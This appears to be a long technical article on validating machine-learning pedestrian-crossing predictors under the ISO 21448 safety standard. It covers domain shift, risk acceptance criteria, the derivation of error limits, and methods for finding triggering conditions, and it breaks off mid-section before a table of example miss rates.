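# Validating learned pedestrian-intention predictors under ISO 21448 when the data shift

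## What the predictor does and what ISO 21448 asks of its developer

A pedestrian-intention predictor, or crossing predictor, is a machine-learning model that uses a moving car's sensor data to estimate how likely a person near the road is to start crossing within the next few seconds. Automated cars and driver-assistance systems can use the estimate to slow down before the person steps out. ISO 21448 is the International Organization for Standardization's road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers cars that work as built but still endanger people because the specification left something out or the technology reached its limits.

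A crossing predictor can run without a single software bug and still give a probability near zero for a person who is about to cross. How often it does so depends on how much the street ahead differs from the video it was trained on. Its developer has to find the situations in which such errors are dangerous and argue that the situations nobody has listed add little enough risk. Suppose a company trains a predictor on clear-weather video from Toronto and wants to put it into cars for a rainy European city. The difficulty is working out how much of the Toronto evidence still applies there.

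### The prediction task

Most researchers work on a fairly uniform version of the task. The model receives about half a second of video of one pedestrian, typically 16 frames at 30 frames per second, and classifies that person as crossing or not crossing. In *IntFormer* (2021), which describes one such model, the last input frame falls between one and two seconds before the event. The event is the pedestrian's first step into the road or, for someone who never crosses, the last frame in which they are visible to the camera. *Learning Trajectory-Conditioned Relations to Predict Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2023) explains that this gap is meant to leave time for an emergency manoeuvre. The time the car has before it reaches the place where the pedestrian steps out is a different quantity, which depends on the car's distance and speed.

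The inputs vary more than the timing. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* (2021) lists a typical set:

- a cropped image of the pedestrian and their immediate surroundings;
- the corner coordinates of a bounding box, the rectangle that an object detector draws around the person;
- body pose, as the positions of joints and limbs;
- a map of the whole scene that marks road, pavement and vehicles;
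- the speed of the car itself.

Several of these inputs come from other learned models, whose errors can cause a crossing predictor to go wrong. For example, the pose software that *IntFormer* relies on sometimes fails to find a limb and fills in zeros.

Newer designs add structure to the same kinds of input. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) drops the pose input and first forecasts where the pedestrian's bounding box will be over the next two seconds. It draws the forecast onto the camera image and combines it with a small graph that links the pedestrian to the nearest stretch of road and pavement, to the largest vehicles and to other people in view. Landry and Akhloufi trained it to tell crossers from non-crossers on 4,770 labelled sequences from PIE, which is one of the field's two standard datasets, along with JAAD. The output has stayed the same. *ESIA* (2026) also gives a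 crossing probability for each pedestrian in view, again for one to two seconds ahead.

The predictor outputs a probability, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the car treats the person as a crosser. A missed crossing occurs when the probability stays below the threshold and the person crosses. A false alarm occurs when the probability rises above the threshold and the person stays on the kerb. Lowering the threshold reduces missed crossings but increases false alarms, without any change in the model.

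The word "intention" in the name causes some confusion between wanting to cross, which is a state of mind, and crossing, which is an event that a camera can record. A person waiting at a red light may want to cross for a full minute without moving. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) distinguishes the two, but much of the literature does not. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, found that "intention prediction" and "action prediction" were used almost equally often, and that both nearly always meant a forecast of what the person will do.

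The figures for PIE suggest that pedestrians often want to cross without doing so. Human observers watched clips from the dataset and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross; by their averaged votes, 1,285 of 1,834 did. In the version of the data prepared for predicting actions, 499 of 1,781 pedestrians crossed in front of the car. Despite its name, the usual pedestrian-intention predictor forecasts crossings. These are better to predict for a safety argument because a developer can check them against the recording, whereas the observers' votes are opinions about what someone else wanted.

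### From a probability to the brake

Prediction comes after perception, which detects and tracks people, and before planning, which chooses the car's speed and path. In *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020) studied human drivers to work out what a planner should do with a prediction. The team, from the car supplier Bosch, recorded 74 hours of driving in southern German towns and picked out 2,238 cases in which a pedestrian crossed ahead of the car. For each case, they measured the smallest time gap, which is how many seconds the car would have needed to reach the pedestrian at its current speed. The median was 2.84 seconds, and only about a quarter of the gaps were shorter than 2.1 seconds.

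One of their recorded cases shows the benefit of anticipating a crossing. The driver began to brake lightly 1.1 seconds before the pedestrian entered the car's path, and the gap was still 2.1 seconds when the pedestrian left the path. If the driver had held a constant speed, the gap would have shrunk to half a second.

Herman and colleagues propose that an automated car imitate this. The planner defines a "comfort zone" along the car's path, whose length is the distance the car covers in three seconds. The predictor gives the planner a probability distribution over the pedestrian's future positions. The planner adds up the probability that falls inside the future comfort zone and brakes if the total passes a threshold. A plain crossing predictor gives only the probability that the person will step out, so the planner has to estimate where they will be afterwards.

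Errors matter more when the predicted crossing is closer in time. If the predictor expects a pedestrian to cross in one second, the car has to brake hard, which can itself cause an accident if nobody crosses. Herman and colleagues therefore accept false alarms in only 2.5% of negative cases at one second, but in 15% at four seconds, when the car only has to slow gently. Missed crossings also matter less at the longer range, because the planner has time to correct them.

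### The standard and its revision

ISO 26262, the existing safety standard for car electronics, covers faults such as a broken sensor, a memory chip that corrupts a value, or a programming error. It assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cases where that assumption fails, such as a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly or copes badly with varied conditions. It states that these factors are relevant to machine learning and expressly includes the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its scope. ISO 26262 therefore applies when a failing processor corrupts the crossing probability, and ISO 21448 applies when the processor works correctly but the model misjudges a man with a pushchair.

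ISO 21448 began in January 2019 as a 54-page publicly available specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which has since been withdrawn. It was aimed at emergency braking and at driver assistance of levels 1 and 2, where a human still watches the road. The full standard, published in June 2022, runs to 181 pages and extends to all levels of driving automation. It also redefines the terms of the hazard model and adds a clause on what the manufacturer must do once customers are using the function. The standard provides an argument framework and guidance on measures. ISO gives further guidance on AI in road vehicles in a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800. Neither document replaces type approval, the legal permission to put a vehicle on the market.

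A second edition of ISO 21448 is under way. ISO lists the 2022 edition as "to be revised", and the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, Germany's standards institute, gives 14 October 2025 as the start of the work. The latest stage on ISO's project record is 20.20, the opening of the study of a working draft, dated 3 July 2026. Working drafts come early in ISO's procedure, so the 2022 text will remain the one to meet for some time. The scope statement that ISO has posted for the new edition matches the old one, so it doesn't show what the committee means to change. ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*), from which ISO 21448 borrows part of its vocabulary, is also being revised, and a working draft of its vocabulary part reached its next stage in March 2026.

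### From a missed crossing to harm

The core of ISO 21448 is a chain of causes. Suppose that on a wet evening in the European city a woman under a large umbrella walks towards the kerb. The umbrella hides her head and shoulders, and this is the triggering condition, ISO's term for the specific condition of a scenario that initiates the system's reaction. It activates a functional insufficiency. In this case the insufficiency is one of performance, because the Toronto video contained few umbrellas and the model came to depend on seeing heads and shoulders. (If the company's requirements never mentioned umbrellas, there is an insufficiency of specification too.)

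The predictor now gives a crossing probability of 0.1 for a woman who is about to cross. ISO calls this an output insufficiency, meaning a wrong or inadequate output from one element of the system. If nothing else in the car makes up for it, the car holds its speed when it should slow down, which is hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. A hazardous event occurs once the woman is in the lane and the car is still holding its speed. Harm follows if neither she nor anyone in the car prevents the collision.

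A missed crossing therefore sits in the middle of the chain. Under ISO's definitions, an element's output insufficiency can contribute to hazardous behaviour "by itself or in combination" with those of other elements. A single-point functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour directly, while a multiple-point one does so only if another element falls short at the same time. Which kind the umbrella exposes depends on the car. If the planner relies on the crossing probability alone to set the speed, the insufficiency is single-point. If the same model is in a car with independent emergency braking that stops in time for anyone in its path, the insufficiency is multiple-point, because the braking must also fall short before the woman is in danger. The same error rate can be tolerable in the second car and unacceptable in the first, so the predictor's accuracy alone cannot show whether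 a vehicle is safe.

An engineer who discovers that umbrellas lower the model's accuracy has found what ISO 21448 terms a *potential* triggering condition and a *potential* functional insufficiency. Both terms lose the word "potential" once someone establishes that the weakness can contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

How long an error lasts also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that the standard's basic model has no concept for the pattern of errors over time, although this pattern often decides the outcome. A car can make up for losing an obstacle for one frame by braking a little harder afterwards, but not for losing it throughout the approach. Crossing predictors also make intermittent errors. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested the PedFormer model on PIE and found an accuracy of 91% when they averaged over the successive predictions for each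 pedestrian. Accuracy fell to 80% when they counted a pedestrian as correct only if every prediction was right. Neither figure measures the rate of hazardous errors, because the average can hide a lapse at the worst moment and the stricter score penalises lapses that a planner would smooth over.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also point out that a detector is right or wrong about an obstacle that exists now, whereas a forecast has no such ground truth, only a range of possible futures that it should represent fairly. If the predictor assigns a crossing probability of 0.1 to each of ten people in similar circumstances and one of them crosses, its probabilities were correct, but a planner with a threshold of 0.5 has missed a crossing. Even with a perfect model, the planner would miss some crossings because people had not yet shown what they were going to do, and the vehicle has to be safe despite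 those misses.

### Known and unknown scenarios

A developer cannot trace this chain for every street corner, so ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions: whether the developer has identified the scenario, and whether it can lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the four resulting areas in the current wording. For the Toronto predictor they might look like this:

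| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult walks straight to a marked crossing in daylight, and the car slows | Area 2: an umbrella hides the upper body, and the car does not slow |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a street performer on stilts crosses, nobody thought of it, and the car slows anyway | Area 3: something no engineer has thought of makes the model miss a crosser |

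Under the 2019 text, the developer should enlarge Area 1 and shrink Area 2 to an acceptably small size, either by improving the function or by limiting its use, such as switching it off in heavy rain. Area 3 should shrink as far as an acceptable level of effort allows, and every hazardous scenario found there moves into Area 2. Area 4 needs no work. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the whole method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains.

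Two things make this scheme harder to apply to a learned predictor than to a conventional function. First, the boundary between hazardous and not hazardous depends on where the trained model fails, which may not follow any condition a person would think to write down. Retraining also moves the boundary, so a scenario in Area 1 can end up in Area 2 in the next software version. Second, the 2019 text suggests picturing the size of each area as the proportion of scenarios that fall into it, so the areas change size when the car moves to another city, even if the software stays the same.

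Clauses 5 to 13 of the 2022 standard set out the scheme as a sequence of activities. The right-hand column shows how each activity applies to the running example.

| Clause | Activity | For the Toronto predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify the function and design the system | State the operational design domain (the conditions the function is meant for), including rain |
| 6 | Identify hazards and set acceptance criteria | Consider a car that fails to slow for a crosser, and one that brakes hard for nobody |
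| 7 | Look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Examine umbrellas, wet reflections, unfamiliar crossings |
| 8 | Modify the function | Retrain, add a sensor, lower the speed in rain |
| 9 | Plan verification and validation | Decide which streets and how much data |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Test the conditions found under Clause 7 |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Search for missed crossings that nobody anticipated |
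| 12 | Evaluate whether the function is safe enough | Recommend or refuse release |
| 13 | Monitor in operation | Collect missed crossings from cars in use |

The developer may work through the clauses out of numerical order. As Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the process, the developer goes to Clause 8 if a risk fails the acceptance criteria at any step, and starts the cycle again in response to findings from cars on the road.

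The predictor also has no obvious place in the sequence. Clause 10 has headings for verifying sensing, planning algorithms, actuation and the integrated system, in line with a sense-plan-act model of the car. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) uses the same division when it locates insufficiencies either in the whole system or in one of those elements. A crossing predictor uses the sensors' output and feeds the planner, so someone has to assign it a place explicitly. Otherwise, a developer who tests only under the sensing and planning headings could leave it out.

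### How the data can shift

All of this depends on tests, and test results show performance under the conditions tested. Domain shift occurs when the data a model receives in use follow a different distribution from the data it was trained or tested on. The predictor tries to estimate the probability P(*y* = 1 | *x*), where *x* is everything it receives about a pedestrian and the outcome *y* is 1 if the person crosses. A new city can differ in three basic ways.

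Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes but the probability of each outcome given the input, P(*y* | *x*), does not. In rain, people put up umbrellas and hoods, headlights smear across wet tarmac, and drops collect on the camera lens. A person who leans forward and quickens their step at the kerb is as likely to cross as a person doing the same in dry Toronto, but the pixels differ, and the training data contain few or no images like them.

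The share of crossers can change, which statisticians call label shift: P(*y*) changes, while crossers as a group, and non-crossers as a group, look as they did before. The published datasets differ widely here. About 28% of the pedestrians in the PIE action data cross, against 7% of all the pedestrian tracks that Herman and colleagues recorded in Germany. Part of that difference reflects whom each team chose to track, and about 40% of the German crossings came from actors whom the team had placed along the route. Still, the figures serve to show what a changed share does to a probability. Under label shift, the correct odds in the new place are

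new odds = stated odds × (new share odds ÷ old share odds),

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Take a model whose probabilities are right where 7% cross, and move it to a place where 28% do. A stated probability of 20% ought then to be about 56%, so a planner with a threshold of one half will let real crossers through as missed crossings. In the opposite direction a stated 50% ought to be about 16%, and the car brakes for people who stay where they are.

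A change in the share of pedestrians who cross can also distort a model's score. Rasouli and Kotseruba report that PedFormer's average precision, which measures how well it ranks crossers above non-crossers, falls from 0.95 when the car is stationary to 0.16 when it is travelling above 30 km/h. They attribute this to the way the car's motion changes the image and to pedestrians' greater uncertainty in front of a moving vehicle. But in their samples, 79% of the cases with a stationary car were crossings, compared with under 4% (25 samples) in the fastest group. A random ranking scores roughly the share of crossers, so much of the fall would occur even if the model were equally skilled at every speed. The score at high speed is poor, but it is several times higher than a random ranking's.

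Finally, the same cues can come to predict different behaviour, which is concept shift, a change in P(*y* | *x*) itself. A person who walks up to a marked crossing without slowing will probably keep going where drivers reliably stop, but a person with the same gait at the same distance is more likely to halt at the kerb in a city where drivers do not stop. Herman and colleagues raise a related concern, that models trained on their German recordings may be limited to regions with similar culture and traffic rules. More video from the city where the model was trained cannot fix the problem, because what the model learned is correct for that city.

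ISO 21448 allows for such differences. A validation target is the measurable value a developer uses to argue that the risk is acceptable. By ISO's definition, it depends on the target market and the operational scenarios, so a target set for Toronto does not automatically apply in another city. The company in the example should expect all three shifts at once, but some are easier to detect than others. It can see rain and umbrellas in unlabelled video from the first wet day of driving. It has to count how many pedestrians cross to learn whether that share has changed. It also has to record many people in the new city who glance or step towards the kerb, and note which of them cross, to learn whether each cue still predicts crossing as it did in Toronto.

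## Setting an acceptable risk and turning it into an error limit for the predictor

Before the company can decide whether the Toronto predictor misses too many crossings in the new city, it has to set a limit. ISO 21448 gives no figure but requires an acceptance criterion, which ISO defines as a criterion "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so the choice is partly a moral one that no test can settle. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people, so damage to the vehicle alone doesn't count.

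The criterion applies to the whole vehicle, so the company has to derive an error limit for the predictor from it, and the standards give little guidance on how. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" for single elements of a system without defining it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. They write that ISO 21448 "stays vague" on how to break a vehicle-level criterion down to components, and that ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI, assumes somebody has already done so.

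### How much risk is acceptable

A criterion can be qualitative. In ISO's example, a lane-keeping system tugs at the wheel when it shouldn't, and the developer can compare the tug with a side gust of wind, which drivers are known to cope with. A collision with a pedestrian has no such harmless equivalent, so the developer needs an acceptable collision rate. The standard lists four rationales for choosing one, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) sets out the data that each requires.

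| Rationale | The risk is acceptable if | Data the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as what exists (GAMAB or GAME, from the French) | the new system brings no more risk than comparable ones | criteria for established systems, or accident statistics from the target market |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | the system adds very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | mortality statistics from the target market |
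| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | no further reduction is reasonably practicable | a study of which further measures are feasible |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | fewer people come to harm with the system than with human drivers | an analysis of how much risk the system removes |

Risk acceptance principles such as GAMAB and ALARP can lead to quite different limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how European transport regulation uses GAMAB to hold new systems to the existing state of the art. That works well for railways with a long safety record, but it is a weak test if the only comparable crossing predictors are poor. ALARP on its own sets no upper limit on risk, because the best predictor anyone can reasonably build might still miss too many people.

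According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving performance as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties the criteria to the system's operational design domain. The domain matters because human drivers also do better in easy conditions. If the company switches its function off in rain, it should compare the car with people driving in dry weather. Werling and colleagues warn that narrowing the domain can therefore make the criterion stricter.

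They write the positive risk balance as a formula:

*k* × injury rate of the system < injury rate of human drivers,

where *k* is a safety factor greater than 1, and the inequality has to hold separately for light-or-worse, severe-or-worse and fatal injuries. In their illustration, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With *k* = 2, the system would be allowed half of that. They leave out collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the car can't prevent. A developer of a crossing predictor would have to apply this exclusion with care, since it could remove many people who step out where they have no right of way, and these are people the predictor is there to anticipate.

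All these figures are averages, which can hide a high risk to a particular group of people. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore separates "global" criteria, which apply to the system's operation as a whole, from "scenario-based" ones. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) reports the same idea in Clause 7 of ISO 21448, which requires the residual risk to be below the acceptance criteria and also rules out any known scenario with an unreasonable risk for specific road users. Suppose one crossing pedestrian in 5,000 uses a wheelchair. A predictor that misses every wheelchair user and nobody else has the same average miss rate as one that misses one person in 5,000 at random, but only the second could satisfy both requirements.

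### From a benchmark to a validation target

Betschinske and colleagues reduce the standard's quantitative reasoning to five steps and apply them to automatic emergency braking, using an example from the standard's annexes.

1. **Identify a hazardous behaviour.** The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and the car behind may run into it.
2. **Choose a benchmark.** Here it is the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers.
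3. **Derive the acceptance criterion.** Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the year's rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions. One factor then makes the result stricter, and another corrects for collisions that followed justified braking.
4. **Derive the validation target.** The developer picks a test method and turns the criterion into a value with a clear pass or fail. For road tests, this can be a distance to drive without any needless braking, which depends on the confidence required.
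5. **Evaluate.** The team drives the distance. If the car brakes needlessly even once, the test has failed, and the team may have to modify the system and start a new test.

The benchmark in this example is too strict because it counts every needless braking as a collision, but it is also too lenient because it assumes the system prevents every human rear-end collision, which no emergency brake can do. Neither error shows in the final distance, so a reviewer has to look at step 2 to find them.

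Most missed crossings do no harm. In the braking case from Herman and colleagues, for example, the pedestrian would have got clear even if the driver had not slowed down. The strict assumption would still count every crossing the Toronto predictor misses as an injury. To account for the harmless misses, the company has to break the path from encounter to injury into factors.

### Risk as a product

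For the woman with the umbrella, the factors are how often the car meets a crossing pedestrian, how likely it is that an umbrella hides the person's head, how likely the car then is to hold its speed, how likely it is that nobody averts the collision, and how likely the collision is to cause an injury of the severity in question:

injury rate = encounter rate × P(condition) × P(hazardous behaviour | condition) × P(not averted | all of the above) × P(severity | all of the above).

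The vertical bar means "given". If the company knows every factor except one, it can set the left-hand side to the accepted rate and solve for the missing one. Werling and colleagues do this for a car that must react to a vehicle stopped partly in its lane. They assume that the situation arises once in 50 hours, that a car which doesn't react always collides, and that one in ten of these collisions is fatal. If they allow one fatal collision in a billion hours, the system may fail to react at most 5 times in 10 million.

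Safety engineers already use such figures to set error limits for learned components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to allocate part of a safety objective to a learned sign detector. The allocated figure becomes the limit on how often the detector may fail to confirm a sign.

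Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 similarly multiplies the rate of hazardous behaviour by the probabilities of exposure, of losing control and of severe harm. Putze and colleagues find three faults in this formula. First, each probability depends only on the step just before it, although it should depend on everything earlier in the chain. Second, the formula covers a single hazardous behaviour, although one kind of injury can have several causes. Third, it takes the last three factors as "known from field data", although the system can change them. For example, a car that mostly uses main roads will meet different pedestrians from one that cuts through side streets.

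Their replacement is an upper bound that adds up the causes:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(*T*) × P(*B* | *T*) × P(*E* | *B*, *T*) × P(harm | *E*, *B*, *T*).

The sum runs over every known combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E*. Umbrellas, low sun and children between parked cars each add a term, so each uses up part of the accepted risk. The sum is an upper bound because several causes can be present at once, and some harm is then counted twice. The bound holds only if all harm comes from combinations the developer has identified, since the sum leaves out the unknown hazardous scenarios of Area 3.

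### Gaps in the standard's vocabulary

The definitions matter because two teams that separate these factors differently will get different numbers. Putze and colleagues traced how the standard's terms build on one another and found that "hazardous behaviour", which many of the others rely on, is not defined in ISO 21448 or ISO 26262. ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour, and it also uses the term to define a triggering condition. Its diagrams show hazardous behaviour as the result of a triggering condition, so using them to supply the missing definition would be circular.

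ISO 21448 takes the term "exposure" from ISO 26262, where it means being in a situation that can be hazardous if it coincides with the "failure mode under analysis". This definition does not fit a predictor that misjudges a person under an umbrella, because the predictor is working as built and has no failure mode. ISO 21448 also uses "occurrence" for the probability of meeting a triggering condition, but explains the term only in a note.

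Putze and colleagues propose small repairs that start from harm. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, as in ISO's general guide for writers of safety standards, and hazardous behaviour as "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard". Building on these definitions, they relate exposure to hazardous behaviour instead of a failure mode and define occurrence separately. They would also extend the ISO 26262 definition of controllability, which considers the people involved, to include the automated system.

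The circular definitions probably matter little in practice, because engineers will agree that a car which holds its speed towards a crossing pedestrian is behaving hazardously. The question of who can control the event is more likely to change a result. Suppose the car has emergency braking that prevents nine in ten of the collisions that would follow a missed crossing. One team counts the braking under hazardous behaviour, so the car "fails to slow" only if the braking fails too. Another counts it under averting the collision. Either choice works, but a company that combines the first team's factor for hazardous behaviour with the second team's factor for averting the collision credits the braking twice and underestimates the risk tenfold.

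Putze and colleagues also observe that none of Clauses 6, 7 and 9 requires a developer to quantify risk. They report that in Germany, compliance with ISO 21448 is enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment under the national regulation on autonomous vehicles. If they are right, a company could meet the standard without stating how many crossings its predictor may miss.

### A limit for the Toronto predictor

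Suppose the company does want a number. Every figure in this calculation is an assumption, chosen to be easy to follow:

- The company accepts one injury collision from missed crossings per 10 million km.
- The car meets one crossing pedestrian every 2 km, which makes 5 million crossings in that distance.
- One missed crossing in 1,000 ends in an injury.

The predictor may then miss at most 1,000 of the 5 million crossings, a miss rate of one in 5,000. The company would need to observe thousands of crossings to test this limit.

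The third assumption has the weakest support because it depends on the car's speed, its brakes, any independent emergency braking and the pedestrian's reactions. The error limit changes in proportion to the value assumed.

| Missed crossings that end in injury | Misses allowed per 10 million km | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.000002 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.00002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0002 |
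| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.002 |

The calculation can also start from the predictor's error rate and work out what the rest of the vehicle must achieve. If a predictor missed one crossing in ten, it would miss 500,000 crossings in 10 million km, and the rest of the vehicle would have to prevent injury in all but one of them. The safety argument would then depend almost entirely on safeguards other than the predictor.

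The number of crossings also varies from place to place. In the German recordings, pedestrians crossed ahead of the car about 30 times an hour, though the routes were chosen for variety and some of the pedestrians were hired actors. At an average speed of 20 km/h, also an assumption, that makes three crossings every 2 km instead of one. For the same model and accepted risk, the limit would fall to about 0.00007.

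The company also has to decide what counts as one missed crossing. A single wrong video frame rarely matters. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the car's tracking software loses a stopped car ahead only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and it takes five more misses to cause a crash. For the crossing predictor, the sensible unit is a pedestrian whose predicted probability of crossing stays below the threshold until the car can no longer slow in time. The limit of 0.0002 would not apply to a miss rate per frame.

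### Factors that move together

Multiplying average values gives the right answer only if the factors don't vary together. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances, as Werling and colleagues point out.

The running example shows the size of the error. Suppose one crossing in ten takes place in rain and the two error rates are as follows.

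| | Crossings | Miss rate | Misses | Injuries per miss | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4,500,000 | 0.0001 | 450 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| Rain | 500,000 | 0.0011 | 550 | 0.0055 | 3.0 |

The average miss rate is 0.0002, which is the limit. The injury probability, averaged over dry and rainy crossings, is the assumed one in 1,000. Multiplying these averages gives one injury per 10 million km, but the two rows add up to more than three. The estimate is too low because it averages the injury probability over all crossings, while more than half of the misses happen in rain. The company can avoid this error by calculating the injury rate separately for each kind of weather or by measuring how often actual misses lead to injury.

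Speed has a similar effect, because a faster car may detect a pedestrian too late to stop and any collision is more severe. Werling and colleagues simulated their blocked-lane example with such dependencies included and found a severe or fatal injury rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly seven times their illustrative benchmark for all human driving. They attributed most of that rate to the car's initial speed. Dependence can also lower the risk, for instance if pedestrians take more care on wet days, and ignoring it then makes the risk look too high.

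The standard addresses part of this problem. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), Clause 6.3 requires a developer who uses exposure to argue for a lower risk to consider how the scenario and the triggering condition depend on each other. A move to another city can change that relationship. If people in the new city walk more in wet weather than people in Toronto, umbrellas and crossings coincide more often, even if both cities have the same number of rainy days.

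### A separate limit for false alarms

A predictor that labels everyone a crosser meets the limit of 0.0002 because it never misses a crossing, but it would make the car brake for every person on the pavement. Needless braking is also hazardous because it can throw passengers forward or cause a rear-end collision. Betschinske and colleagues require developers to carry out the steps after hazard identification separately for each hazardous behaviour. BMW's framework likewise has different requirements for avoiding collisions and for avoiding unnecessary braking above a comfortable level.

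The same arithmetic, again with assumed figures, limits how often the car may brake hard needlessly. If the company accepts one injury from needless braking per 10 million km, and one in 10,000 needless hard brakings injures somebody, the car may brake this way 10,000 times in that distance, or once every 1,000 km. If 7% of pedestrians cross, as in the German recordings, the car passes about 66 million non-crossers in 10 million km and may brake hard for only 0.015% of them.

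Even the strictest false-alarm rate that Herman and colleagues accept, 2.5% at one second, is far higher. The figures aren't directly comparable, because theirs counts individual predictions instead of people, and they chose it as a reasonable working point without deriving it from an injury rate. But if the car braked hard for 2.5% of the non-crossers in the example, it would brake unnecessarily about once every 6 km.

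The same model must meet the limits on missed crossers and needless braking at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more crossers but also causes more needless braking, so there may be no threshold that meets both limits. In that case, the company would have to improve the model, make the car react more gently to uncertain predictions, or restrict where it drives.

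## Finding the conditions that make the predictor wrong

A limit of one missed crossing in 5,000 is of little use until the company knows where to look for misses. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers this search, which amounts to four steps:

1. List the potential functional insufficiencies, meaning whatever the predictor might do badly.
2. List the potential triggering conditions that could expose each of them.
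3. Find out whether each condition really activates the insufficiency.
4. Judge whether the car's response is acceptable.

ISO 21448 splits the analysis into planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. Rain on the lens belongs under sensors, and an unfamiliar crossing habit fits best under planning. Misuse is also a potential triggering condition, for example when a driver switches the function on in heavy rain even though the manual rules this out.

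*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) applies the first two steps to a car passing parked vehicles. The insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in the hidden area. The analysis also finds a gap in the specification, which did not mention hidden areas that can contain pedestrians. One resulting requirement is that the training data include labelled hidden areas.

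The third step is to run experiments that change one thing at a time, such as filming the same actor on the same street with and without an umbrella. Patel and Jung point out that comparing two datasets doesn't isolate a triggering condition, because the sensor, the location and the mix of objects all change together.

Simulation makes such experiments cheaper. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates scenarios and runs them in a simulator. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the automated system violates a safety constraint at any point in the run. The test is clear but applies to the whole scenario, whereas ISO's definition refers to a specific condition within one. If the simulated car hits a child who runs out between two vans at dusk, the developer still has to repeat the run at noon, then with a walking child,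 then without the vans, to find which conditions led to the collision.

For the fourth step, suppose the predictor misses a person who is about to cross 80 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the car needs almost six seconds to get there, so later predictions can correct the error and the company may accept the response. If the person is only 25 metres ahead, the car has less than two seconds, so the company should probably reject the response. The tests under Clauses 10 and 11 can still overturn an acceptance made at this stage.

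### Methods of searching

ISO 21448 refers to three established methods of safety analysis. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) criticises all three for relying on what experts already know and adds two methods that use recorded data.

| Method | Starting point | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | One element and one way its output can be wrong | The effects of a single weakness, such as pose software that loses a limb | Errors that need two weaknesses at once |
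| Cause tree analysis | A hazardous event, traced backwards | Combinations of known causes | Causes that influence one another |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | The control loop and its unsafe commands | Wrong or late feedback, even if no part is broken | How likely each cause is |
| Bayesian network | A diagram of causes, with probabilities learned from data | How much each listed condition raises the error rate | Conditions missing from the diagram |
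| Mining of recorded data | Scenes with errors that the diagram makes improbable | Conditions the experts left out | Conditions absent from the recordings |

Cause tree analysis adapts the fault tree, which treats basic causes as independent and combines them through logic gates. This approach suits weather poorly because rain darkens the street and brings out umbrellas, so the three conditions tend to occur together. Each also makes a miss more likely without making it certain.

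An analyst using STPA identifies which commands would be unsafe and why the controller might issue them. In ISO's example, as Adee reports it, a motorway pilot fails to brake because it has inadequate feedback about an obstacle, and possible causes include a blocked sensor and a delayed message. For the Toronto predictor, the unsafe command is to hold speed while someone is about to step out. An analyst who draws the control loop will notice that the planner sets the car's speed and the predictor takes that speed as an input, which a list of street conditions would not reveal.

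A Bayesian network can separate conditions that occur together. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. Suppose the company finds these miss rates, which are invented for the example:

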